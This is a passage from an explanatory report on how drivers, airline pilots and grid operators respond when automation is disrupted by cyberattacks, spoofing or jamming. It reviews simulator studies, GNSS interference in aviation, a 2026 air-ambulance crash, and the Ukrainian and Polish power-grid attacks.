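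Six drivers took over after the silent fault and nine after the ransom message, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody took over in a third drive where nothing failed. Only one of the six who took over after the silent fault had noticed that the turn signals were missing, so most probably took over for some other reason, such as unease about the overtaking. The message did affect drivers' attention, as 24 went back to their puzzle after it, compared with 32 after the silent fault.

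One driver saw the ransom message, took over and crashed about four seconds later. The automation was working, so the driver would probably have been safe doing the puzzle. This crash belongs to class (c) in the earlier classification, where the harm comes from the person's own attempt at recovery. It was one crash in nine simulator takeovers, which is enough to show that the problem can occur but not how often.

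Drivers who took over after the message also typically varied the steering wheel angle about three times as much as the automation did. Payre and colleagues interpreted this as poorer control, although some extra steering is to be expected when a person takes over halfway through a manoeuvre. The drivers' speed control was less affected, and all but one of them kept the car safe.

Drivers in the two experiments made opposite mistakes. Aliebrahimi's drivers often let a failing car keep driving, while one of Payre and colleagues' drivers took over from a car that was not failing. To avoid both mistakes, a driver has to know whether the fault affects the car's ability to drive. A blank instrument panel doesn't show this, and a ransom message seems likely to mislead the driver about it.

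### What side tasks cost

Ban and Jeon at Virginia Tech tested 45 people in a simulated level 4 car for *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*. One group of 15 had nothing else to do, a second group typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game with the experimenter. After about two minutes, a message about a cyberattack appeared on the car's screen with a beep, and the person had to press a pedal. Each participant saw six different messages.

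| Side task | Average response time (seconds) | Situation awareness score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 | 84 |
| Typing | 4.57 | 29 |
| Typing and word game | 4.62 | 30 |

The side tasks delayed people by about 0.8 seconds, or 20 metres at the car's speed of 55 mph. People who had been typing could press a pedal nearly as quickly as the others, but they knew much less about the road they would have had to drive on. The word game made little further difference to reaction time or awareness. The results might have been different after a longer journey, since people in a level 4 car could be absorbed in something else for an hour.

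Ban and Jeon point out that even the people with no side task were slower than the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, which they give as 2.15 seconds. They suggest this is because cyberattacks are harder to understand than ordinary takeover requests. Liang and colleagues give the meta-analysis average as 2.72 seconds, which makes the gap smaller but still more than a second. A simpler explanation is that people may have been reading the messages, which were about 25 words long. This fits the finding that they responded no faster to messages that seemed to concern safety than to messages about things like the wrong phone name.

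The experiment is also weaker evidence about takeovers than the response times suggest. The beep always alerted people to the attack, and a pedal press could mean anything from braking to acknowledging the message. The car's driving never changed, and nobody had to bring it under control. All the participants were between 20 and 35 years old.

Ban and Jeon describe an earlier experiment by Louw and colleagues that comes closer to an unannounced failure, although it did not involve an attack. Level 3 automation failed several times without a takeover request. The first time, drivers stared at the instrument display where the failure appeared and were slow to look back at the road. After several failures, they looked less at the display and more at the relevant parts of the road. This suggests that some of the delay comes from novelty and would shrink with practice.

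### Warnings, explanations and instructions

A car that detects an attack could warn the driver. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues compared such warnings with training. They divided 32 young drivers at the University of Massachusetts into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. In the training, which took about ten minutes, people learned what to do if their vehicle behaved strangely. Everyone then drove a simulated car in which they heard a siren, saw two warning signs light up on the dashboard and finally felt the car change lanes by itself. The attack warnings came about five seconds after each event began.

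Drivers read the warnings, but the warnings alone did not make them significantly more likely to pull over. The trained group's odds of pulling over were six to seven times those of the group that received nothing. With only eight people in each group, the true figure could be very different, but the direction makes sense. The warnings about the siren and the dashboard said that drivers might be uncomfortable or distracted and left the response up to them, whereas trained drivers had already been told what to do. Ban and Jeon report a similar pattern in an experiment by Wang and colleagues with level 3 automation, where training led to more timely braking and some drivers ignored or misread the warnings.

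Pulling over is not always right, though. Parker and colleagues' trained drivers also pulled over when they heard a siren, and some of them waited for it to stop, drove on and pulled over again when it restarted. A careful driver should stop once for a siren, but repeated stops would help an attacker who wanted to hold up traffic.

Explanations from the system might help drivers choose what to do. In 2025, Li, Gao and colleagues at Penn State University put drivers in a level 3 simulator under different types of attack and gave only some of them an explanation. Their preliminary results, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, suggest that explanations improved situation awareness more for some attacks than for others. But an explanation can also give the driver more to take in. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust*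 (2026) found that an interface that explained itself did not significantly shorten takeover times in a level 3 experiment with 64 drivers and no attacks.

The largest effects come from a study on real roads. In Lanigan (2025), *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, 50 people each drove a truck of about 12 tonnes around a route in Colorado with a researcher on board. At the same place on each drive, the speedometer and the engine-speed dial fell to zero, all the warning lights came on, including a red "Stop" light, and an alarm beeped continuously. The truck still drove normally. The event ended after 60 seconds, or sooner if the driver stopped.

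One group of drivers knew nothing in advance, a second knew that a cyberattack might happen, and a third knew this and also had instructions to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over. Lanigan measured reaction time until the driver's foot was fully off the accelerator.

| Group | Average reaction time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No information | 30.29 |
| Told of a possible attack | 16.12 |
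| Told of a possible attack and how to respond | 7.53 |

Everyone who had the instructions stopped. In the group with no information, five of the six professional drivers stopped, but only one of the 11 ordinary drivers did, despite the red light and the alarm. Lanigan had expected most people in every group to stop. Ordinary drivers without information travelled an average of 828 metres during the event, compared with 224 metres for those with instructions. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that awareness alone is not enough.

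The drivers were steering the truck all along, so this was not a takeover from automation. They did not have to put anything aside or work out where they were on the road, yet ordinary drivers mostly kept going. People who had been watching a video would probably not do better.

The instructions probably help less in everyday driving than these figures suggest. Participants heard about the attack just before a short drive, and a driver briefed a year earlier might react more like someone given no information. The instructions also told people to pull over, so the 100% stop rate partly reflects obedience. Lanigan filled the no-information group first, so that its members wouldn't hear about the attack, and randomly assigned only the later participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, the study counted anyone who never released the accelerator as reacting in 60 seconds,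 so the averages for the slower groups may be too low, which would understate the benefit.

Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, gave one group of drivers at Old Dominion University a placebo programme, because simply attending a session about driving could account for some of the benefit of training. All the drivers then faced three types of attack in a simulator during automated driving. Those with the real training looked more often at the information that mattered and controlled the vehicle more steadily. This is better evidence than a higher rate of pulling over, because it shows how well people drove, not only whether they followed an instruction.

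### How an attack differs from an ordinary failure

Takeover research is mostly about failures in which the car detects its own limits, warns the driver clearly and keeps driving while the driver gets ready. An attack can prevent any of these.

During an attack, the driver may get no warning. In Payre and colleagues' experiment, the car never asked anyone to take over, and most people carried on with what they were doing. That was harmless because the car drove well. In Aliebrahimi's experiment, drivers' failure to act sometimes led to crashes. The average of 2.72 seconds comes from people who were asked to take over, so it doesn't measure how long someone takes to decide that they need to act without a request.

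Drivers may also mistake an attack for a fault or dismiss it as unimportant. Lanigan's experiment gives some indication of how much this matters. All the drivers saw the same lights and dials, but those given no information took nearly twice as long to react as those who knew that an attack was possible. However, the second group was also expecting something to happen, and might have reacted just as quickly if Lanigan had told them to expect an electrical fault.

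Drivers should often respond to an attack as they would to an ordinary fault. If the car is ignoring stop signs, for example, the driver needs to stop it either way. The cause matters more when the driver has to decide what other information to trust. After an ordinary fault in one instrument, the driver can reasonably rely on the others, but after an attack several may be wrong at once.

The displays may be false, as they were in Lanigan's truck, where the speedometer read zero at about 40 mph. A driver could disprove that reading by looking out of the window, but a plausible false reading would be harder to catch. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator often noticed that an instrument was wrong and followed it anyway, and they had far more training than a motorist. None of the driving experiments has measured how well people take over while relying on a false but believable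 display.

Most of these experiments did not compare attacks with ordinary failures, so they cannot show whether people respond worse to attacks.

| Experiment | Who was driving beforehand | Comparison with an ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aliebrahimi | The car (level 2) | None |
| Payre and colleagues | The car (level 3) | Partial: a silent fault and a visible ransom message |
| Li and colleagues | The car (level 3) | None: types of attack, with and without explanations |
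| Ban and Jeon | The car (level 4) | None |
| Petkac | The car | None: real training and a placebo |
| Lanigan | The person | None: same event, different information beforehand |
| Parker and colleagues | The person | None |

Nobody has yet measured in a car how much worse drivers do when someone has chosen the circumstances against them. Payre and colleagues come closest, but the two failures they tested differed in visibility as well as cause. The ransom message was impossible to miss and the missing turn signals were easy to overlook, so any difference in behaviour could come from visibility alone. A fair test would give two groups the same failure of the automation. One group would get a clear request to take over and ten seconds to respond in light traffic. The other would get no request, in heavy traffic, with a misleading display.

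## What do pilots do when their cockpit systems are attacked?

Airline pilots should cope with a failing system better than drivers do, because they rehearse faults in a simulator, usually once or twice a year, and can ask a controller for help. But they also depend more on their instruments, because at night or in cloud they cannot check a display by looking out of the window. The crew of flight 447 lost control after an accidental fault. Smith and colleagues tested what pilots do when an attacker falsifies their instruments and warnings.

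### Three attacks in a simulator

The experiment concerned three systems. The collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, commands the crew to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when the aircraft is approaching the ground dangerously fast. The instrument landing system guides the aircraft to the runway by radio, and its glideslope shows the crew whether they are too high or too low.

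Smith and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified to fly the A320, some of whom had since moved to larger Airbus aircraft. Each pilot made four flights of about half an hour, one to get used to the simulator and one for each of the three attacks.

| False information | First response (of 30 pilots) | Eventual response | Felt the aircraft was less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain alarm | 20 abandoned the first approach | 12 switched the alarm off, 18 landed with it on | 14 |
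| Collision alerts | 29 obeyed the commands while the system was on full alert | 11 put the system on standby, 15 kept traffic alerts only, 4 stayed on full alert | 28 |
| Glideslope | 26 abandoned the first approach | 4 landed by eye at the first attempt, 26 tried another kind of approach | 19 |

The false terrain alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground, with the aircraft in a normal position for landing. Twenty pilots abandoned the approach, most of them within another 100 feet of descent, and they said that procedure made the choice automatic. Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the alarm as false. When it sounded again on the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots who had gone around switched it off, eight landed with it on, and one went around again before switching it off on the third. Most pilots therefore flew no more than one extra approach because of the attack, which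 was less disruption than Smith and colleagues had expected.

The collision alerts were harder to manage. Pilots must obey a manoeuvre command within seconds, and some said they normally get one a year at most. In this flight the attack could produce ten alerts. Pilots who lowered the setting, so that the system showed traffic but gave no commands, did so after 4.5 commands on average. Some then put the system on standby, which stops it from looking for other aircraft. Six pilots took avoiding action of their own, such as climbing above their planned altitude, and two flew back to the airport they had come from. Three pilots kept obeying commands they believed were false, because they thought lowering the setting was the greater risk. Pilots have no checklist for false collision alerts, which may explain why their responses differed so much.

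Obeying the commands was also dangerous. A steep climb or descent can injure passengers who are out of their seats, and it can take the plane towards other aircraft, whose systems then issue their own commands.

The false glideslope kept the aircraft too high but set off no alarm, and everything looked right until the pilots came out of the cloud at around 1,000 feet and saw the runway lights. Those who abandoned the approach did so at 930 feet on average, a little over a minute before touchdown. They then had to decide how much of the landing system to trust. Nine switched to satellite navigation, eight used only the landing system's sideways guidance, six landed by eye, two asked the controller for radar guidance and one used a radio beacon. Once the pilots had worked out what was wrong, they found this attack fairly easy to handle, and some had met faulty glideslopes in their normal work.

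### Giving up the safety system

All 30 pilots kept their aircraft safe. But after the two attacks that used alarms, many of them switched off the terrain alarm or the collision-avoidance system because it had become a distraction that took time away from flying. They then flew on without a system meant to prevent collisions, which the attacker in these scenarios could not have switched off directly. Smith and colleagues point out the contradiction that the aircraft was less safe in theory, while its crew believed they were keeping it safe.

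A pilot's switch to a weaker mode resembles the result of a downgrade attack on a computer protocol, except that the pilot chooses the weaker mode after thinking about it. The downgrade also outlasts the disturbance. No pilot in the terrain scenario said they would trust the alarm later in the same flight, and one pilot in the collision scenario compared the alerts to "crying wolf".

Frequent false alarms are not enough to justify ignoring a terrain alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that crews meet a real terrain danger on one flight in a million, and that interference causes a false alarm on one flight in a hundred. There are then 10,000 false alarms for every real one, so a crew that ignores them all will nearly always be right. Ignoring them is still a bad policy, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the ground is much worse than an unnecessary climb. The pilots in the simulator had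 a better justification, since they could check the alarm against other information. The land was broadly flat, some of them knew the airport, and most of those who switched the alarm off were sure of their position.

Ignoring a terrain alarm could be fatal among mountains on a dark night. One pilot who ignored the alarm and landed said that in a real aircraft the choice would depend on the weather and on how busy and tired the crew were. On most flights, a crew that stops using one of these systems will not need it again before landing, so the added risk to any single flight is small. The overall risk grows if many crews do this, or if they do it where the danger is greatest.

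### How far to trust the results

Several features of the experiment probably made the pilots look worse than they would in service. Each flew alone, whereas in an airliner one pilot can investigate a fault while the other flies. An experimenter pressed buttons when asked and acted as air traffic controller, but gave no advice. The simulator ran on two gaming PCs with generic controls and modelled an A330 because Smith and colleagues could not find a reliable A320 model. Eight pilots said the set-up limited them heavily, and 18 said it limited them somewhat.

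Other features of the study probably made the pilots look better. They had volunteered for a study of aviation cybersecurity, so they expected something odd. They faced the attacks in a fixed order, with an interview after each one, so by the last flight they had recent practice in doubting their instruments. As in most of the driving experiments, no comparison group saw the same false information caused by an ordinary fault. The exact counts could therefore be quite different in a real cockpit. The finding that pilots turn down a system that keeps interrupting them is easier to believe, since 27 of the 30 said they would respond to the terrain alarm the same way in a real aircraft, and all 30 said so about the collision alerts.

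### Pilots who did not expect an attack

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) told participants that their simulator experiment was about cockpit design. The 21 pilots in the main results flew by hand towards Munich and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. For ten of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round while they were still eight miles away, as if they had just flown over it. Every pilot flew the approach twice, once without a warning and once after a controller told them that a cyberattack might have compromised their systems. For the other 11 pilots, whose needles worked properly, the warning was a false alarm.

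| Situation | Average workload (0 to 100) | Turned too early |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 0 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 3 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, correct warning | 42 | 3 of 10 |

The workload figures are the pilots' own ratings. The attack also changed where pilots looked. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, pilots attacked without warning spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60% for pilots who were neither attacked nor warned. The attacked pilots were trying to solve the navigation problem, which left less attention for flying the aircraft.

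A correct warning may have prevented three early turns, and a false one may have caused three. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if both estimates are accurate, roughly half of all warnings would have to be correct before warnings prevented more errors than they caused. That would be hard to achieve when real attacks are rare. A more specific warning might work better, because this one did not name the affected system and the controller would not answer further questions. The pilots said afterwards that they had wanted to know which parts of the aircraft the attack had affected and what the consequences might be.

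Pilots in the attack group were also far more experienced, averaging about 6,100 flying hours compared with about 950 in the other group. That experience should have helped them, but the younger pilots might have had more recent practice at following a beacon by hand, so it is hard to say which group the difference favored.

An attack without a warning significantly reduced the pilots' trust in their aircraft, but a single false warning did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.95 after the unannounced attack and 5.49 on a normal flight. Gontar and colleagues expect that repeated false alarms would also reduce trust. The A320 experiment fits that expectation, since most pilots tolerated four or five collision alerts before turning the system down.

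Airline pilots on seven simulated A320 flights from Munich to Hanover, who did not know the study's real purpose, never suspected a cyberattack, but they often dealt with its effects. When the flight management computer froze on two of the flights, they noticed immediately and handled it as a routine failure because they train for it. An altered approach path would have brought the aircraft down short of the runway. On five of six flights, the crew caught this by comparing their altitude with the approach chart. On the sixth, the crew did not make the comparison and gave up the landing only at the minimum height, when they could not see the runway.

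The same pilots did worse with false information that looked like ordinary paperwork. They accepted wrong weight-distribution figures on six of the seven flights. Crews often receive several such updates before departure, although some of the pilots said they would have investigated such a large change on a real flight. The pilots rejected a false route change both times it arrived, and a crew would normally have to agree such a change with a controller. Pilots, like drivers, can defeat an attack without recognising it, but they need an independent source of information and a habit of checking it.

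### False positions and false alarms in service

Airline crews now encounter false navigation signals on real flights as well as in simulators. Jamming blocks signals from navigation satellites such as GPS, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the aircraft calculates the wrong position, altitude or time. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, dates the sharp rise in such incidents to August 2023.

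There is no single reliable measure of how common satellite navigation interference is. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*, a page from a pilot training company, cites a finding by the airline association IATA that the rate of signal loss per 1,000 flights was 65% higher in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. It also cites a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide, on average, in June 2025. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a weaker source, gives a count by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, of 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, and a separate estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. ICAO's count works out at about 57 events a day and the separate estimate at more than 1,300 flights a day, so the two must be based on different kinds of count. The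 figures safely support only the conclusion that interference grew quickly and that many crews have now experienced it.

Most of the spoofing and jamming that pilots encounter does not seem to be aimed at them. CANSO says that it affects civil aviation mainly on flights over or near conflict zones, and that airlines are not direct targets. A speaker quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* explained that the signals from state-owned systems spill over large areas. There are exceptions. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US government's auditor, GAO, lists spoofing and jamming among several cyberattacks that have delayed flights and put safety at airports at risk. But as evidence about the handover to human control, most of this interference is better grouped with accidents than with attacks.

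False terrain alarms are among the most troublesome effects. Newer ground-proximity warning systems look ahead by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a stored terrain map. If the position is wrong, the system may warn of a mountain ahead when the aircraft is cruising safely above all terrain. The FAA's *GPS Interference*, a set of slides, warns that the alarms can repeat and that crews cannot mute them or turn them down. A pilot then has to ignore them or carry out the mandatory escape manoeuvre.

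Many pilots ignore warnings from the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS). OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, wrote in *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), "We are starting to get used to ignoring EGPWS warnings". Its members added that they had once always followed these warnings. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) advises crews to switch off the system's look-ahead function before they enter an affected area, if their airline has approved this, so that it cannot raise false alarms at cruising altitude.

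The pilots in the A320 experiment made much the same choice, but here it has become a written procedure. Switching off the terrain warning makes sense in the cruise, since airliners normally fly higher than any mountain. The crew may need the warning during the descent, but they have to remember to switch it back on, and it may not work when they do. According to the workgroup's findings, as presented to ICAO, the system does not operate correctly after spoofing even when the satellite signal returns, and a receiver can look normal to the crew while it still holds false data. Telling the flight management computer to disregard GPS does not solve this, because the terrain warning still uses GPS.

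A crew that left the interference hours ago may therefore get a false alarm on approach, or no alarm when the ground is close. Other functions can fail at the same stage. Boeing (2026) lists effects including wrong guidance on the pilot's head-up display and the loss of some automatic landing capability, which returns work to the crew when they are already busy.

The workgroup called this a normalisation of risk and feared that it could undo decades of work to stop crews from flying working aircraft into the ground. Its survey drew nearly 2,000 responses from crew members, about 70% of whom rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme, according to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024). Pilots who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to respond, and the ratings measure concern rather than accidents. No one has yet measured how often crews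 who are used to false alarms ignore a real one, which is the most important number and would be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

### A crash during a jamming test

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso in New Mexico hit a mountain, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events but does not yet give a cause.

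The aircraft took off at about 23:52 on a clear, moonless night. Eight minutes later, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. They replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. They then asked for a GPS-based approach, but soon changed the request to an instrument landing system approach. The controller was also helping three other aircraft that had lost GPS, one of which had trouble identifying a ground beacon.

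At the controller's request, a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and signals from the aircraft returned to normal at 00:07. Less than a minute later the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso and offered to land visually. The controller agreed, and at about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that jamming could resume. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, stood between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft struck them at about 9,950 feet, roughly five minutes after the jamming resumed.

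The crew's flight briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable in the area that night. It also listed the weather station at Ruidoso as out of service, and the charts prohibit flying either of the airport's instrument approaches without a local pressure reading for the altimeter. The crew may therefore have had fewer alternatives than the airport's equipment would suggest.

Views differ on how much the jamming mattered. The US Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) treats it as a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation. *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, connects the crash with earlier near-misses around the same test range. Retired airline pilot John Cox told the Associated Press that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an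 airplane" (Funk, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026). Cox also asked why a crew who could see the runway would not have seen the mountain. One possible answer is that pilots can see a lit town on a moonless night but not an unlit ridge in front of it. The investigators do not expect to publish their conclusions until 2027.

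## What did the attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids do to manual operation?

A blackout usually gives people more time than a cockpit emergency, because pilots who lose GPS have to keep flying while they work out what to do. An electricity company that loses remote control can send people out to switch the power back on by hand, as attackers forced Ukrainian companies to do in 2015 and 2016. In Poland in 2025, attackers cut off remote control of wind and solar farms and stopped part of a heat and power plant.

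### How operators switch power from a distance

*A Tale of Two Industroyers* (Salazar, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical electricity company runs its part of the grid. Operators in a central control room watch the network on screens and send commands to substations, which house transformers, switches and measuring equipment. A small computer at each substation, called a remote terminal unit, sends readings to the control room and relays commands to the equipment. The most important commands open and close *circuit breakers*, heavy switches that disconnect or reconnect part of the grid. If the company loses remote control, a crew has to travel to the substation, check the equipment and work the breakers there, keeping in touch with the control room by telephone or radio.

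A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage in a line or a piece of equipment. If it detects a fault, it opens a breaker within a fraction of a second, before the excess current can burn anything out. According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, one common type detects short circuits on transmission lines about 10 to 300 miles long. No person could react as quickly as a relay, so a crew working the breakers by hand still depends on relays to protect the equipment.

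### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. Whitehead, Owens and colleagues reconstructed the afternoon in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (2016) from their own research and public accounts. The attackers opened the first breaker at 3:30 pm, began on a second company a minute later and reached the third at about 4 pm. They used the companies' own control screens, and operators could see the breakers opening but could not stop it. At 4:10 pm, staff at one company disabled an account the attackers were using, but the attackers carried on with another. Staff eventually shut down the whole remote-control system. One company cut off outside access in time to save only one substation.

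The companies themselves made the final switch to manual operation. Their remote control still worked, but the attackers were using it, and staff had to give it up to get them out. Control room staff could then no longer see the state of the network or operate breakers. Crews drove to more than 50 substations and restored power by hand, mostly after dark, since the sun sets at around four in Ukraine in late December.

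Most accounts say that restoring power took six hours, which is best understood as the longest anyone waited. The company serving the Kyiv region first reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) says the whole recovery took less than four hours.

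The attackers had also prepared to hinder the recovery. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how they ruined the devices that linked control rooms to substation equipment, which forced engineers into the field. They wiped computers and arranged for backup power supplies to switch off. Automated calls flooded the telephone lines of two of the companies and disabled one call centre for three hours.

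The telephones mattered because a company without working screens can still learn a lot from customers who ring to complain. The Kyiv region's company later said the calls had slowed its response, because it had neither its displays nor reports of where the power was out. Someone who helped compile an early analysis told Insurance Journal (2016) that the attackers had "sort of blinded them in every way possible". This is the clearest example of class (b), in which an attack also hinders the people who have to take over.

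Phil Tonkin, who was then responsible for protection and control at the British company National Grid, recalls in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that engineers already planned for a failed relay, lost communications or an operator's mistake as separate problems. After the Ukraine attack, they also had to plan for an attacker causing all of them at once. The Kyiv region's power company at first recorded the flood of calls as a technical failure, a reasonable guess if one looked at the call centre separately from the other failures that afternoon.

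Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who helped investigate the attack, argue in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that people often mistake the six-hour recovery for a defensive success. They attribute the recovery largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually" because they had dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment before. The defences had failed, and the companies went without their automation for almost a year.

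Other accounts support the claim that the damage lasted well beyond that night. According to Idaho National Laboratory, staff still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months after the attack and were running the substations by hand. Whitehead and colleagues note that the manufacturer could not repair the ruined communication devices. In March 2016, SANS and E-ISAC described the companies as still "operationally constrained".

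SANS and E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low, because it affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers for a few hours, but thought the companies themselves would probably rate it as high or critical. Without remote control, routine operations that operators used to do from a desk could require a trip to a substation. If a bad storm had hit during the months without remote control, crews would already have been busy with work that machines normally did. Outage statistics count the hours without power but not this longer period, when a company has less capacity to deal with the next problem.

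### Kyiv, December 2016

The attack on 17 December 2016 hit one substation in the transmission network, which carries power in bulk to the distribution companies. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it cut off about 200 megawatts of demand, compared with a little over 130 in 2015, but the outage lasted only an hour and a quarter. Crews again switched the power back on by hand, and they had only one site to deal with, down from more than 50 in 2015.

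Accounts differ on how many people lost power. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) gives the figure as a fifth of Kyiv's residents, while Idaho National Laboratory says fewer customers were affected than in 2015. Both could be right, since one customer may be a household or a large building.

The attackers worked the breakers by hand in 2015, but in 2016 they used software. According to Lee and Conway, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes could now take 45 seconds. Staff had about an hour to react in 2015 and saved one substation. With 45 seconds, they would probably have saved none, and all their useful work would have come after the power was off.

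Analysts at first saw the Kyiv attack as another attempt to cause a blackout and prolong it. The later conclusion that they were counting on the restoration to do damage comes from Joe Slowik, in Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*. As SecurityWeek and Dragos summarise his reconstruction, the plan was roughly this:

1. Open the breakers, so that the power goes off.
2. Delete files on the control computers, so that operators have no clear view of the network and cannot easily restore remote control.
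3. Disable the relays that protect the equipment from excess current.
4. Wait for operators to restore the power by hand, which would send current through unprotected equipment and might damage it.

The operators themselves would carry out the last step as part of their job. A crew that restored power quickly would reach the dangerous moment sooner.

The attackers opened the breakers but disrupted far fewer control systems than the hundreds they had targeted. Their attack on the relays failed because of software errors, so the relays were still working when operators restored the power.

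The order of the steps is the best evidence for Slowik's interpretation. Disabling a relay that guards against excess current adds little to a blackout once the power is off, because no current is flowing through the line. It matters only when the power comes back, so the attackers probably had the restoration in mind.

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) interprets the attack differently, as a plan to cause an outage and then "disable the tools needed to restore it". On that view, the attackers wanted to prolong the blackout, since engineers who found the relays out of action might have refused to switch the line back on until they had repaired or replaced them. This would make Kyiv another case of class (b). The two interpretations differ only in whether the attackers expected the crew to check the relays or to hurry. Nothing public from the attackers settles the matter, and Dragos refers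 only to their "most-likely intention". Dragos also sells protection for industrial systems, which gives it some interest in the more alarming interpretation.

The failure of the relay attack doesn't count for much against Slowik, because bugs can explain it even if the attackers seriously meant to disable the relays. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz ran the software against several types of equipment and found that it worked on some and not on others because of its many bugs. A better objection is that the software had abilities it did not need in Kyiv, as Lee and Conway point out, so the presence of a component is little evidence of the plan for that night. That objection is weaker for the relay component, because the attackers tried to use it.

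It is less certain that the plan would have worked. Disabling a relay leads to damage only if excess current flows while the relay is out of action and every other safeguard fails to stop it. Utilities often install several relays for the same purpose, which supports Slowik's own caution. If the equipment had been damaged, the outage could have lasted for months or longer, according to the Dragos report that SecurityWeek quotes. That is plausible, because a utility may have to wait more than a year for a new large transformer.

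The Kyiv attack is still the clearest public candidate for class (c), an attack that does its harm through the victims' own efforts to recover. It also complicates the lesson of 2015, when recovering quickly was almost entirely good. Lee and Conway now suggest that operators who detect an intruder at a substation should stop planned maintenance and run the grid cautiously until they have verified the equipment is sound. They add that a utility might reasonably switch off a line on purpose, as some do when wildfire risk is high.

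Suppose, to use invented figures, that checking the relays adds two hours to a blackout, and that damage to a transformer would extend it by three months, or about 2,160 hours. Checking then shortens the expected blackout if the chance of damage without a check is more than about one in a thousand (2/2,160). After an ordinary storm, the chance that somebody has disabled the relays is presumably far below that, so crews should restore power without checking. After an obvious attack, the chance may well be above that threshold. The right procedure therefore depends on whether staff know that they have been attacked, and they often don't.

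### Poland, December 2025

The attacks in Poland took place on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer security teams, published its main account in January 2026 and a follow-up in August.

A large wind or solar farm feeds power into the grid through its own substation. These substations normally have no staff, and the regional distribution company monitors and controls them remotely. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says that attackers damaged equipment at the substations of at least 30 farms, leaving the distribution companies unable to communicate with the substations or control them. The farms kept generating electricity, although the attackers had enough access to interrupt that too. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

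The attack disabled the backup but left the automation running, so nobody had to take over generation. This was nearly the reverse of what happened in Ukraine, and it did no immediate harm. But if something else had gone wrong and the distribution company had needed to disconnect a farm quickly, it would have had to send someone through the snow or find a way to isolate the farm from elsewhere in the network. Staff presumably also had to visit the substations to repair or replace the damaged equipment, since they could no longer reach it remotely.

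In two cases, the attackers disabled protective relays, which the attackers in Kyiv had tried and failed to do. Generation continued, which fits the earlier point that a disabled relay does no damage unless a fault follows. These cases are weak evidence about Slowik's scenario, because the farms had no blackout and so no crew had to switch the power back on.

The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but its security software blocked them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a more successful attack on a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. At about 7 am, a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water stopped. The attackers had halted the controllers, the small computers that run this equipment, and locked the staff out of them.

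Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. At about 7:30 am, the staff began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and loading backup copies of the programs. This kept the outage short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. Buildings and hot-water pipes also cool slowly, which probably gave the staff some extra time.

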